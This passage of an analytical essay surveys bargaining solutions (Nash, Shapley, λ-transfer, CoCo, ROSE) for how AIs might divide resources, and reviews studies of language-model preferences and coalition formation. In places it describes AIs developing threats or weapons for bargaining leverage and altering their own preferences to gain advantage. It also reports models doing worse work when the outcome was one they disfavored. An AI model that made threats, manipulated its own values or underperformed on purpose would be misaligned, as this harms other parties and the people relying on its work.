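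Several arguments support Nash's rule. It is the only rule that reaches the Pareto frontier, is unaffected by rescaling, treats players alike and meets either of two further conditions. The first is that removing options nobody would have chosen doesn't change the result. The second is that if some players' payoffs are fixed and the rest renegotiate, they reach the same terms again. Treutlein finds the second very appealing. He also describes a model in which the parties take turns making offers and talks may break down after each rejection. As the chance of a breakdown shrinks towards zero, the result approaches the Nash solution.

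The Nash solution depends on the number of players. Suppose A, B and C can share a surplus of 1 unit if all three agree. The Nash solution gives each a third. If A and B merge before bargaining with C, the merged system gets half, or a quarter each for A and B. If A and B are the only players and A makes a copy of itself that bargains separately for the same goal, that goal gets two thirds of the surplus instead of half.

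The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a common alternative, gives each player the same fraction of the most it could gain. When two players with the same goal bargain with a third, they together get only half the surplus. Treutlein considers this a flaw because they are two of the three players. It could be an advantage for AIs that can easily copy themselves, since they would have less reason to make copies to gain a larger share.

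### A compromise that two AIs would leave

The Nash solution assumes that if anyone refuses, the whole agreement fails. Treutlein gives an example with additively separable utilities in which two of three players can make a separate agreement.

| Project | A's work gives A, B, C | B's work gives A, B, C | C's work gives A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own | 3, 0, 0 | 0, 3, 0 | 0, 0, 3 |
| One that suits A and B | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 2.5, 2.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
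| One that suits everyone | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

If all three work alone, each gets 3. In the Nash solution, C works on its own project, while A and B put a third of their effort into the project that suits them both and the rest into the one that suits everyone. The payoffs are (4.33, 4.33, 5.67). But A and B can secure 5 each by working only on the project that suits them both, so they block this outcome. They block the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for the same reason, since it also gives C the largest gain.

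An equally weighted sum of utilities does no better. Under it, A and B both work on the project that suits everyone, and the payoffs are (4, 4, 7), which A and B also block. The outcome (5, 5, 3) is stable, and a joint successor would choose it if C's weight were between a third and a half of each of the others' weights. But the AIs would have to know which outcomes were stable before they could choose those weights.

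C gets exactly 3 in every stable division. It can secure 3 alone, and it can get more only if A or B helps it. C has little to offer in return, because if it gave up its own project, it would lose 3 and the others would each gain only 0.5. C therefore gains nothing from cooperation, even though A and B could help it a lot while giving up little themselves.

If payments were possible, C could pay A and B 1.5 each from its payoff at (4, 4, 7), giving (5.5, 5.5, 4). All three would do better than at (5, 5, 3), and no coalition could block the agreement.

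Without payments, the AIs could make the Nash solution stable by changing the disagreement payoffs d. Treutlein points out that if d is in the core, the Nash solution is too, because it gives everyone at least as much as an outcome that nobody would block. If d is (5, 5, 3), the Nash solution is also (5, 5, 3). But the AIs then have to agree on which core outcome to use as d, and if the core contains several efficient outcomes, this is the choice they wanted to use the Nash solution for.

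### Paying each AI for what it adds

Another family of rules, called values, is designed for games in which smaller coalitions matter. With transferable utility, the usual choice is the Shapley value. If players join a coalition one at a time, a player's Shapley value is the average amount its arrival adds to the coalition's total utility, taken over all possible orders.

In the generator game with payments and no spillovers, C adds 1/3 if it joins first or last and 2/3 if it joins second, so its Shapley value is 4/9. A and B get the remaining 23/9, but they could make 24/9 on their own, so they would leave. The Shapley value is based on contributions, so the division it gives can be unstable even when the core is non-empty, as it is here.

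In *Advances in Value Theory*, Hart (1990) lists the properties people usually want in a value for games without transferable utility. The value should match the Shapley value when utility is transferable and the Nash solution when there are only two players, and it should not depend on the scale of anyone's utility.

Lloyd Shapley's own proposal, the λ-transfer value, gives each player a weight λᵢ and treats the weighted utilities as if they were money that players could transfer. It finds the largest total that each coalition could make in this money, calculates the Shapley value, and converts each player's share back into its own utility. If the players can reach those payoffs without any transfers, those payoffs are a λ-transfer value. If not, the procedure repeats with other weights.

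Suppose one unit of Bob's utility is worth 1.58 units of Alice's. The best plan then gives Alice 12.5 and Bob 3.16, so all the gain goes to Alice. To split that gain equally in the imaginary currency, she would have to transfer 1.25 to Bob, but she has no way to do so. If the rate is 1.92 instead, the best plan gives Alice a gain of about 1.31 and Bob a gain of 0.68, which is also worth 1.31 in the imaginary currency. No transfer is needed, and the result is the Nash solution.

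### The dispute over Shapley's value

With three players, the imaginary currency can affect the result even if nobody uses it. In *Values for Games without Sidepayments*, Roth (1980) gave examples in which both the λ-transfer value and an older solution by Harsanyi lead to results he considered inconsistent with rational play.

A simple game with three AIs, A, B and C, shows how the λ-transfer value can go wrong. Only one pair can work together at a time, and an AI left alone gets nothing. A and B get 5 each if they work together. If either works with C, C gets 9 and its partner gets 1. The three can draw lots to choose a pair, but they cannot transfer payoffs to each other. A and B both do best with each other, so the only outcome in the core is (5, 5, 0).

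With equal weights, every pair can make 10 in the imaginary currency, and so can all three AIs together. The Shapley value therefore gives each AI 3⅓. The AIs can reach this division without payments by drawing lots in which A and B work together about 63% of the time, so it is the λ-transfer value. But A and B have no reason to accept it, because the calculation treats C as if it could share its 9 units to attract a partner, which is impossible in this game.

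Aumann's *On the Non-transferable Utility Value* (1985) responds to Roth's examples and to similar ones by Wayne Shafer. One possible defence of giving C a share is that A and B may not find each other immediately. If A thinks B may be about to join C, it might accept 1 unit from C rather than risk getting nothing. This defence depends on how the AIs negotiate, because the risk is small if A and B can talk freely and sign a contract.

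In the same period, Aumann showed that six axioms single out the λ-transfer value. Hart recounts that the same axioms single out Harsanyi's solution if they apply to the payoffs for every coalition and not only to those of the grand coalition. The axioms alone therefore don't determine which of the two to use.

Harsanyi's solution takes more account of what smaller coalitions can really do. In the example, A and C can share equally only by taking 1 each, so C's 9 units give it much less influence. Hart (1985), in *Nontransferable Utility Games and Markets*, calculated this solution for Roth's and Shafer's examples and found that the difficulties disappeared and the results were close to intuition.

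Harsanyi (1980), in *Comments on Roth's Paper*, replied more generally that solutions for cooperative games often have such difficulties, and that the best way to avoid them is to model the bargaining itself.

Hart and Mas-Colell (1996), in *Bargaining and Value*, model bargaining as a series of rounds. In each round, a randomly chosen player makes a proposal, which needs everyone's consent. If someone refuses, there is a small chance that the proposer drops out for good and the others continue without it. As this chance shrinks, the result approaches the Shapley value when utility is transferable (TU) and the Nash solution when only the whole group can achieve anything. In general non-transferable utility (NTU) games, it approaches the consistent value, which Maschler and Owen had proposed. Hart and Mas-Colell also show that, within a certain class of variations on this procedure, any that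 leads to the Shapley value in TU games must lead to the consistent value in NTU games.

A realistic procedure does not guarantee a stable result, as the same example shows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Harsanyi's solution | 4.67 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| λ-transfer value | 3.33 | 3.33 | 3.33 |
| Consistent value | 2 | 2 | 6 |

A and B block all three values, and the consistent value is the furthest from the core. In Hart and Mas-Colell's model, A and B cannot leave together while C is still present. If A or B drops out, C gets 9 from the one that remains, so C is in a strong position. AIs that could pair up at any time would have no reason to accept these terms.

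Instability matters less in large groups. Hart describes results by Myrna Wooders and William Zame for TU games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging and no player adds more than a fixed amount to any coalition. In these games, the Shapley value is approximately in the core if every player has enough close substitutes. Wooders and Zame extended this result to NTU games using the λ-transfer value. Thousands of similar AIs might meet the substitutes condition, but a few very different ones would not.

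### Threats that raise a player's share

Every rule that starts from what happens without an agreement gives the AIs a reason to influence that fallback. In one of Treutlein's examples, A and B each get 4 if they cooperate and 3 if neither does. With 3 each as the fallback, the Nash solution is 4 each. But B also has an option that would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 2 and A's from 3 to −3. If both choose their fallbacks to improve their bargaining positions, B threatens to use this option, and the Nash solution becomes 4.75 for B and 2.5 for A, which is less than the 3 A would have got if the two had never negotiated.

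Payments make this worse under the CoCo value, short for cooperative-competitive value. For two players who can pay each other, the rule is

A's share = ½ · (largest total) + ½ · (value of the contest),

where the contest is an imaginary game in which A tries to maximise its own payoff minus B's and B tries to minimise it. In the example, the largest total is 8 and the contest is worth −5, so A gets 1.5 and B gets 6.5. Without B's harmful option, the contest would be worth 0 and each would get 4.

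The online essay *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, by the pseudonymous writer Diffractor, warns that the CoCo value rewards AIs for inventing ways to hurt one another. If an AI develops a weapon it doesn't want to use but its rival would pay $1,000 to avoid, the contest shifts by $1,000 in its favour and it can demand $500. The imaginary currency that extends the Shapley value to NTU games also extends the CoCo value, so AIs without money would have the same incentive.

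Diffractor traces the problem to the assumption that having more options should never reduce a player's share. Suppose two drivers are heading straight for each other, and one car has no steering wheel. The other driver has to swerve. If the first car had a steering wheel, the other driver could demand that they take turns swerving, so an extra option can reasonably leave a player worse off.

The essay suggests using an equilibrium, such as a Nash equilibrium, as the fallback and then splitting the gains from cooperation equally. In Treutlein's example, each AI gets 3 without a deal and 4 with one. But many games have several such equilibria, and the AIs would have to agree on one. With three or more AIs, they would also have to agree on whether those outside a coalition work together. A commenter adds that an AI might change its own preferences before the talks to get a better fallback.

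A later proposal by the same writer, the ROSE value (for random-order surplus extraction), avoids choosing among these fallbacks. For two players who can pay each other, imagine that A moves first and that B then does whatever is best for B. A can pay B just enough to choose the plan with the largest total instead. For each of A's possible actions, this leaves A with the largest total that is still reachable, minus the most that B could get for itself. Let S_A be the best A can do in this way, and S_B the best B can do when it moves first. Then

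A's share = ½ · (largest total) + ½ · (S_A − S_B).

In the example, S_A and S_B are both 4, so each gets 4. B's harmful option doesn't help B. If B used it, A could get at most −3 for itself, but the largest total would fall to −1, so B could extract only 2. More generally, being able to reduce A's utility by a fixed amount, whatever A does, never raises B's share, because using that power lowers the total and A's alternative equally.

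Conditional threats still work to some extent. Suppose B gains an option that gives A 2 and B 5 if A cooperates. If A refuses, A loses 10 and B gets 3. S_B rises to 5, and the shares become 3.5 for A and 4.5 for B. B's gain is much smaller than the harm it threatens, and it would be the same if A lost 1,000 by refusing instead of 10. An AI would therefore have some reason to develop such threats but no reason to make them more and more destructive.

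The ROSE value depends on payments, so it is harder to extend to AIs without a currency. The method is again to look for an imaginary exchange rate at which no AI needs to pay. A game can have several outcomes that meet this condition, which gives the AIs another choice to bargain over, and no one has proved that every game has one. The rule guarantees each AI at least what it could secure alone, but two AIs might still do better by leaving together.

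## What is known about the goals of AI systems and how they form coalitions

The examples so far assign payoffs to A, B and C. Three facts about the AIs' goals determine which example a real division of resources would resemble: whether returns to resources diminish, whether an AI minds what the others produce, and whether its preferences are complete. No one has observed advanced AIs dividing resources, so the evidence consists of experiments on current language models and arguments about what advanced AIs would want.

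### A sure share or a gamble for everything

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagines two movements racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, and animal welfarists want to reduce the suffering in them, even if that means removing habitats. Each side has an even chance of winning and rates victory at 100 and defeat at 0, so each expects 50 from the race. But the ecologists care more about large animals and variety than about the number of insects. If the welfarists removed only the animals that matter least to the ecologists, each side might get a guaranteed 60.

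Compromise works here because each side can satisfy its most important concerns first, so each additional bit of control is worth less to it. Tomasik also describes an agent that values a happy brain in proportion to the square of the brain's size. This agent would rather have an even chance of getting all the matter within reach than get half of it for certain. He thinks such agents are rare, but this is a guess about what people value and provides little evidence about what training might produce.

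Suppose two AIs can either split a billion units of resources equally or fight over them at even odds, with one unit left for the loser.

| Utility from x units | Expected utility from fighting | Utility from an equal split | Change from splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 5 × 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | −50% |
| x | 500 million | 500 million | 0% |
| √x | 15,812 | 22,361 | +41% |
| ln x | 10.4 | 20.0 | +93% |

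The engineer Eric Drexler bases his idea of a "Paretotopia" on the logarithmic case. Treutlein describes this as a case where reaching a deal at all matters far more to the parties than getting a larger share.

Suppose A can accept half of the billion units or demand 90%, and B's refusal would start a fight that destroys a fifth of the pool. If A's returns are linear, demanding 90% is worthwhile unless B is more than 80% likely to refuse. If they are logarithmic, a 6% chance of refusal is enough to deter A. With a pool of only 100 units, the logarithmic threshold would be about 25%, so a larger pool makes A more accommodating. The thresholds depend on how little the loser keeps, because ending up with almost nothing is very bad for an AI with logarithmic returns.

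Treutlein finds gains of the same size without any fighting, in his model of distant agents who spend part of their resources on each other's goals. As before, p is the share of the others that an agent believes have the other goal. With logarithmic returns and r units of resources in each region, the gain is

[(1 − p) · ln((1 − p)r) + p · ln(pr)] / [(1 − p) · ln r] − 1,

as long as pr is at least 1.

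| Share with the other goal (p) | Square-root returns | Logarithmic, r = 100 | Logarithmic, r = 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 70% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5.4% | 17% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 3.3% | 9.4% |

When returns are logarithmic and resources are plentiful, compromise is worthwhile even for an agent that expects few partners with other goals. The exact percentages matter less than the pattern, because adding a constant to an AI's utility would change the percentages but not its choices.

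Diminishing returns make an agreement more valuable, but if the core is empty, it stays empty. If we scale the 42-unit game to 42 billion units, any pair can still leave and take 15 billion each instead of 14 billion. Diminishing returns do reduce the risk the pair would accept. Suppose leaving carries some chance of ending up with a single unit. An AI with linear returns would leave if that chance were below about 7%, but one with logarithmic returns would leave only if it were below about 0.3%.

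### Reasons to expect linear goals

The research organisation Forethought has published several arguments that people in a very rich future would value resources roughly linearly. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* notes that wants with diminishing returns are quickly satisfied, so any linear preference a person has will determine how they use most of an enormous fortune. People whose wants have diminishing returns would also prefer secure resources near Earth to larger but riskier ones far away, so people with linear preferences would end up controlling most resources.

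The first argument assumes a mixture of wants, which an AI that only proves theorems may not have. Another argument, which is easier to apply to AIs, is that an agent might value the total amount of something in the universe with diminishing returns. If that total is far larger than anything the agent can affect, each unit it controls still adds nearly the same value. This partly answers the worry that AIs dividing a whole pool would make payments too large for linear utility to be a good approximation. The whole pool may be small compared with the total if A counts theorems proved anywhere in a vast universe, but the argument doesn't apply if A counts only the theorems it proves itself.

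Linear goals make resources a better means of transferring utility, but they also remove one of the main reasons to trade. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that groups with different moral views have little to gain from trade if both value resources linearly and don't discount the future. The exception is a "hybrid good" that serves both views at once, such as a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise. If the two parties are equally rich, even a perfect hybrid only doubles the value each gets, because each gets full value from the other's half of the resources as well as its own.

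Similar goals may make trade harder. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Annie and Bob both value worship but want to worship different deities, while Claudia mostly cares about the environment. Annie and Bob have no hybrid activity that would serve both their goals, so each probably has more to gain from trading with Claudia.

Two AIs with linear goals can still gain a lot if they want different resources. Tomasik gives the example of agents that want to make paperclips and need planets for their iron and carbon, and agents that want to simulate flourishing lives and need stars for energy. Suppose the planets are worth 100 to the first group and 1 to the second, and the stars are worth 1 to the first and 100 to the second. Each group gets 50.5 if they split everything equally, but 100 if the first takes all the planets and the second takes all the stars.

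But after this trade, neither group has a good way to compensate the other. If the second group wanted to compensate the first, it would have to hand over stars, and it would lose 100 for every 1 the first group gained. The difference in their goals creates the gains from trade, but also prevents the resources from serving as a currency between them.

### Goods that several goals share

AIs with linear goals could also gain from a minor goal that they share. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves, which nobody else values, or with something that everyone values a little, which Forethought calls "consensium". Everyone values a galaxy of their own simulations 1,000 times as much as a galaxy of consensium. If everyone chooses simulations, each person gets the equivalent of 1,000 galaxies of consensium, but if everyone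 chooses consensium, each gets the value of a million.

This result depends on the size of the group. A group of fewer than 1,000 people would do better with their simulations. Among three AIs, switching is worthwhile only if each values the shared good more than a third as much as its own project, so a weak common interest would do little for A, B and C.

No one in the example dislikes what the others make, but the agreement has the same weakness as the shared library. Anyone who leaves can still enjoy the others' 999,999 galaxies of consensium and have their own simulations too. Forethought had hoped that advanced AI would make voluntary contracts for such goods practical, but now considers free-riding surprisingly hard to prevent. An agent might change its values so that it no longer wants the shared good and has no reason to contribute. Taxation by governments is one way around the problem.

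Smaller groups may also share a good that they prefer to consensium. In another of Forethought's examples, a billion of the world's ten billion people are nationalists from the same nation. Each nationalist values a unit of benefit to the nation at 0.01 and a unit of consensium at 0.0001. If everyone contributes one unit to consensium, each nationalist gets a value of one million. If only the nationalists contribute, giving one unit each to their nation, each gets ten million, so they block the worldwide agreement.

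All of this depends on whether agents spend more on shared goods when their spending does more good. Many people seem to give a fixed share of their income to causes beyond themselves, however much good each pound does. Coordination would not lead agents like this to spend more.

### Goals that conflict

Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views "resource-compatible" if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. For example, people with ordinary moral views might be content with the Milky Way, while total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, might prefer all the other galaxies.

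Critics on online forums object that some goals harm each other. One person may see immense suffering in wild nature, while another may see life in a fully managed environment as a kind of torture. A defender of such compromises replied that people who care about suffering on a cosmic scale would give up Earth for enough of the rest of the universe. Such a trade works only for goals that allow exceptions. It would not satisfy D, who wants no star ever enclosed, or two groups that each need the same holy site.

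Tomasik suggests that compensation could settle some of these conflicts. If several factions want to run useful programs that suffer, agents who object could offer them stars and planets to run programs that use more resources but don't suffer. This has the same structure as the generator game, with suffering in place of vibration. But he cites evidence that some people become less willing to compromise over a sacred value when someone offers them money. They seem more willing when the other side makes a concession on another sacred value. A bargain with such an agent therefore needs more than one kind of compensation, and offering the wrong kind may make agreement harder.

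An AI that cares about what others produce is easier to threaten. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's examples, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't, so Alice can demand resources from Bob by threatening to mistreat animals. If an AI cared only about its own theorems, Alice could still threaten to attack its resources, but she couldn't threaten to create something it hated elsewhere.

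Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that spending even a small fraction of resources on carrying out threats could cancel most of the gains from trade. If bad outcomes count for much more than good ones, a little deliberate harm outweighs a lot of benefit. Without such threats, they expect compromise to produce a nearly ideal outcome by the standards of most views, except those on which value rises linearly with resources. They expect the same result under threats only for views on which value has an upper limit, goods can offset harms, and harms don't weigh very heavily.

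### What language models say they prefer

Researchers have started to measure the preferences of language models, the text-trained systems behind most current AI agents. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, presented 23 models with pairs drawn from 500 possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. A model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question several times and in both orders, then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. They gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², so that a model picks x over y with probability

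Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The utilities matched the preferences of larger models more closely. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its outcomes, which matters if AIs are to use lotteries in place of money.

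This is weaker evidence that the models' preferences are complete. Mazeika and colleagues measured completeness by how decisively a model chose, but the model could not decline to choose. It might pick each outcome half the time because it was indifferent between them or because it could not compare them. A better test, as in the example of the lawyer and the clarinettist, would be to improve one outcome slightly and see whether the model then consistently chooses it.

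The study also offers some evidence of diminishing returns. When the researchers varied the quantity N of some good X, such as lives saved in a given country, the utilities often closely fitted a logarithmic curve:

U_X(N) = a_X · ln N + b_X.

The paper calculates exchange rates from these curves. GPT-4o, for example, chose as if one life in Japan were worth roughly ten in the United States. Such a rate holds at every quantity only if a_X is the same for both goods. If a_X were one and a half times as large for one country as for another, with equal b_X, then 100 lives in the first would be worth as much as 1,000 in the second, but 10,000 would be worth as much as a million. A model can therefore have a single utility function for all these goods without a fixed exchange rate between them. The curves also describe lives and other goods in the world, so they may be of little use for predicting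 how a model would value compute of its own.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested judgments about money more directly, though the models were judging on behalf of a person. If the person would pay £30 for one item and £20 for another, £10 should make up for swapping the first for the second. This is close to the condition for transferable utility, since it requires money to have the same value whichever item the person has. The models' answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. Models can thus rank outcomes coherently and still be unreliable about the amounts on which payments depend.

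A stated preference also need not be a terminal goal. Mazeika and colleagues described 20 situations in which one state made another more or less likely, and found that larger models tended to value the earlier state for what it led to. A model's high ranking of property rights for AIs might therefore reflect an instrumental goal, or it might only reproduce a pattern in the training data.

### Whether preferences affect behaviour

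In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models from ten providers carry out the tasks they chose. In one experiment, models chose between a short and a long version of the same task, such as sorting 5 or 10 words alphabetically. They chose the short version more often when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and this difference was larger in more capable models.

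In a second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, with the pairs drawn from 200 questions in ten categories. They almost always preferred questions designed to elicit the kind of text they write when free to write anything, and they avoided ethical judgments and product recommendations. The models also ranked the categories similarly, with a median correlation of about 0.79 between two models' rankings. For professional tasks from nine industries, the median correlation was about 0.5 to 0.6.

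Mazeika and colleagues found a similar convergence in stated preferences, which they attribute to overlapping training data. AIs that agree on which states of the world are best have less to argue about in a division. But if they agree on which jobs are unpleasant, each wants the others to do those jobs, and they have fewer opportunities to swap tasks.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, come closest to testing whether a model will work for a payment. They first had seven models rank outcomes in four areas, including government policies and lives saved in different countries. The fitted rankings predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won a competition. Each pair of prompts promised one outcome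 the model had ranked high and one it had ranked low.

Judges who didn't know which outcome had been on offer preferred the work done for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable improvement. When the models were directly encouraged to try hard, judges preferred the resulting work 77% of the time, so the models could have done better.

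In this experiment, outcomes that the models favored did not work as a payment, but harmful outcomes did make their work worse. When success would fund something the models had probably been trained to oppose, judges preferred their work to work done with no outcome attached only 40.5% of the time. The models may have been following their training and not a goal of their own, but they acted as if they minded what their work would produce. If advanced AIs behaved the same way, they would resemble C in the generator game but lack its ability to pay for a quieter site.

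Zhou and Ackerman promised the model changes in the world rather than resources for its own use. A model might respond differently to an offer of compute, especially if it had a long-term project to use it for.

### Coalitions of language models

In experiments on coalitions, researchers usually choose the payoffs. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, ran 2,400 episodes, most with six agents built on 2024 models (two each from GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3). The agents formed groups to answer questions. Each agent had separate scores for mathematics, facts and logic, and a group's value was the average of its best scores in the three subjects minus a coordination cost of 0.15 · k^1.3, where k is the number of members. The members shared this value equally and could not pay each other.

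A grouping is Nash stable if no agent wants to move to another group or work alone. In one study, 73.2% of episodes reached Nash stability when a prompt guided the agents through the advantages and disadvantages of each group, compared with 41.8% when the agents were asked a plain question. Agents that gave the same answer when asked again were more likely to reach a stable grouping.

The formula gives the first GPT-4 agent a payoff of about 0.57 alone but at most 0.19 in a pair. Every other agent is also best off alone, so the only stable grouping has all six working separately. Yet in one episode that Guo and colleagues present as stable, this agent gave up working alone to join two others, which would have cut its payoff to about 0.04. They estimate that GPT-4 reliably picks the better group when payoffs differ by more than about 0.15, and here they differed by about 0.53.

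Guo and colleagues judged stability by asking the agents whether they wanted to move, and the prompt left the agents to estimate the payoffs themselves. The 73.2% figure therefore measures how often the agents were content with their group, and many of them may have been wrong to be content. The experiment also didn't give the models more of anything they wanted for choosing well, so we can't infer from the results how AIs would bargain over their own goals.

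Nash stability also doesn't account for groups that leave together. In the 42-unit game, an equal split is Nash-stable because an AI that leaves alone does worse, but any pair would gain by leaving together. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), which describes coalition games with 4, 8 and 16 language-model agents, notes this limitation. Neither work tests whether the agents' groupings are in the core.

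*Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) studies agents with overlapping skills, such as planners, coders and checkers. The value of a group is the quality of its work minus the costs of running it, and each additional agent adds less than it would have added to a smaller group. The paper reports a simulation with eight artificial agents and 500 tasks, which used no language models. A simple rule that added an agent only when doing so raised the group's value used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, compared with 38.8% when all eight were used.

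Eslami leaves open whether this game has a non-empty core, but the definitions settle the question. Suppose a group with no members is worth nothing, and let yᵢ be agent i's share of U(N), the value of all n agents together. No agent will accept less than it could get alone, and because of diminishing returns, the agents together are worth at most the sum of what each is worth alone. So

y₁ + … + yₙ ≥ U({1}) + … + U({n}) ≥ U(N).

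The shares add up to exactly U(N), so both inequalities must be equalities. This happens only if no agent's contribution shrinks when others join. If overlapping skills reduce any agent's contribution, the core is empty, even though the agents can divide the value however they like.

If the agents may also split up, the stable outcome is for each to work alone, since no group is worth more than its members are separately. This assumes that every agent can find a job of its own. If there is only one job, two coders can't both leave the group to do it, and what each can get alone depends on whether the other has already taken it. The game then has spillovers, and U(S) no longer describes what a group can guarantee itself.
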